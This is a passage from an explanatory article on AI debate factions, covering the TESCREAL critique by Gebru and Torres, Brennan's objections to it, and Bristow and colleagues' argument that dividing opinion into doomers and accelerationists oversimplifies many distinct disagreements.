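Timnit Gebru and Torres also trace the two groups to a common source, but they focus more on beliefs about the future than on claims about technology. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, presents their paper as an answer to how AGI became such a dominant goal. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four hope to transform humanity through technology. Rationalists try to think more clearly, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

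In the Truthdig essay, Torres argues that these movements share a dream of a vast civilization among the stars, free from death and scarcity, and see superintelligence as the quickest way to reach it. Doomers fear that AI will destroy that future, while accelerationists expect AI to bring it about. Torres acknowledges their differences, calling them "two extremes" and placing the Future of Life Institute's six-month pause somewhere in the middle.

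This history helps explain why arguments about whether to build general AI so often turn to galaxies and immortality, and why Yudkowsky and Andreessen can argue with each other at all. Brennan compares the two men to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections, free speech and equality before the law, shared beliefs that Americans mostly overlook because they take them for granted. But the parties still differ in ways that matter to American voters, just as Yudkowsky and Andreessen differ over whether to build general AI.

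Torres's argument becomes a problem when it moves from the history of ideas to the beliefs of particular people. The essay first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, but later gives a much looser definition, "anyone who's linked to more than one" of them. By the later definition, an effective altruist who reads rationalist blogs would qualify without wanting to live forever or settle other planets.

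Brennan says it isn't unusual for effective altruists to worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. People can fear superintelligence simply because they don't want their children to die. Brennan thinks Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about facts, because anyone who thought AI might kill everyone within 30 years would put it ahead of climate change, whatever their philosophy.

Grouping people by their worldview also hides who agrees about policy. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Gebru and Torres have urged researchers to stop trying to build AGI. On this question they are allies of Yudkowsky, at least for now. Brennan adds that Torres criticizes Yudkowsky for accepting military strikes to enforce a ban, but that Torres doesn't explain how a moratorium could be enforced without a similar threat.

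An academic version of the argument has a similar problem. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes longtermism as a strand of cyberlibertarianism, a free-market ideology whose supporters want to make democratic regulation obsolete. Its main example of cyberlibertarianism is Andreessen's manifesto. But in that manifesto, Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the names of his enemy's campaign. And the treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes, with inspectors, sanctions and legal limits on research, is far from free-market policy.

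The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, uses the term TESCREAL critically, as Gebru and Torres intended, but grants that both doomers and accelerationists sincerely believe what they say.

### Why two camps are too few

Bristow and colleagues write mainly about a different division, between people who care about present harms such as biased software and people who fear extinction. The first group criticized the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter for drawing attention away from harm AI companies were already causing. Bristow and colleagues' reasons for distrusting this division apply equally to the division between doomers and accelerationists.

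People disagree about too many things to fit into two camps. Bristow and colleagues list nine basic questions, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether a global race exists, how much control people have over technology, and whether it is undemocratic for a few AI companies to hold so much power. If each question had only two answers, there would be 512 possible combinations. Many combinations will be rare because some answers tend to go together, but two camps can't describe the rest.

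Many groups fit neither description, including security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and people outside rich countries. Both the left and the right include people who fear uncontrollable AI and people who don't. The supposed enemies also agree about a lot, since most people in both of Bristow and colleagues' camps want stronger regulation and think technology companies don't take their responsibilities seriously enough.

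Bristow and colleagues worry that the stereotypes could become accurate if people keep using them. Someone who agrees with the other side on one question may keep quiet for fear of looking disloyal, and others then conclude that nobody on that person's side holds the view. Bristow and colleagues suggest that people say openly when they agree with their opponents, because listeners trust an endorsement more when they didn't expect it.

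People use labels such as "doomer" so loosely that the two positions become harder to tell apart. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen applies the word to people who think AI will kill everyone, people who worry about hate speech and misinformation, and people who expect AI to take their jobs. Some people in each group want AI stopped, and others want only to change how companies build or use it.
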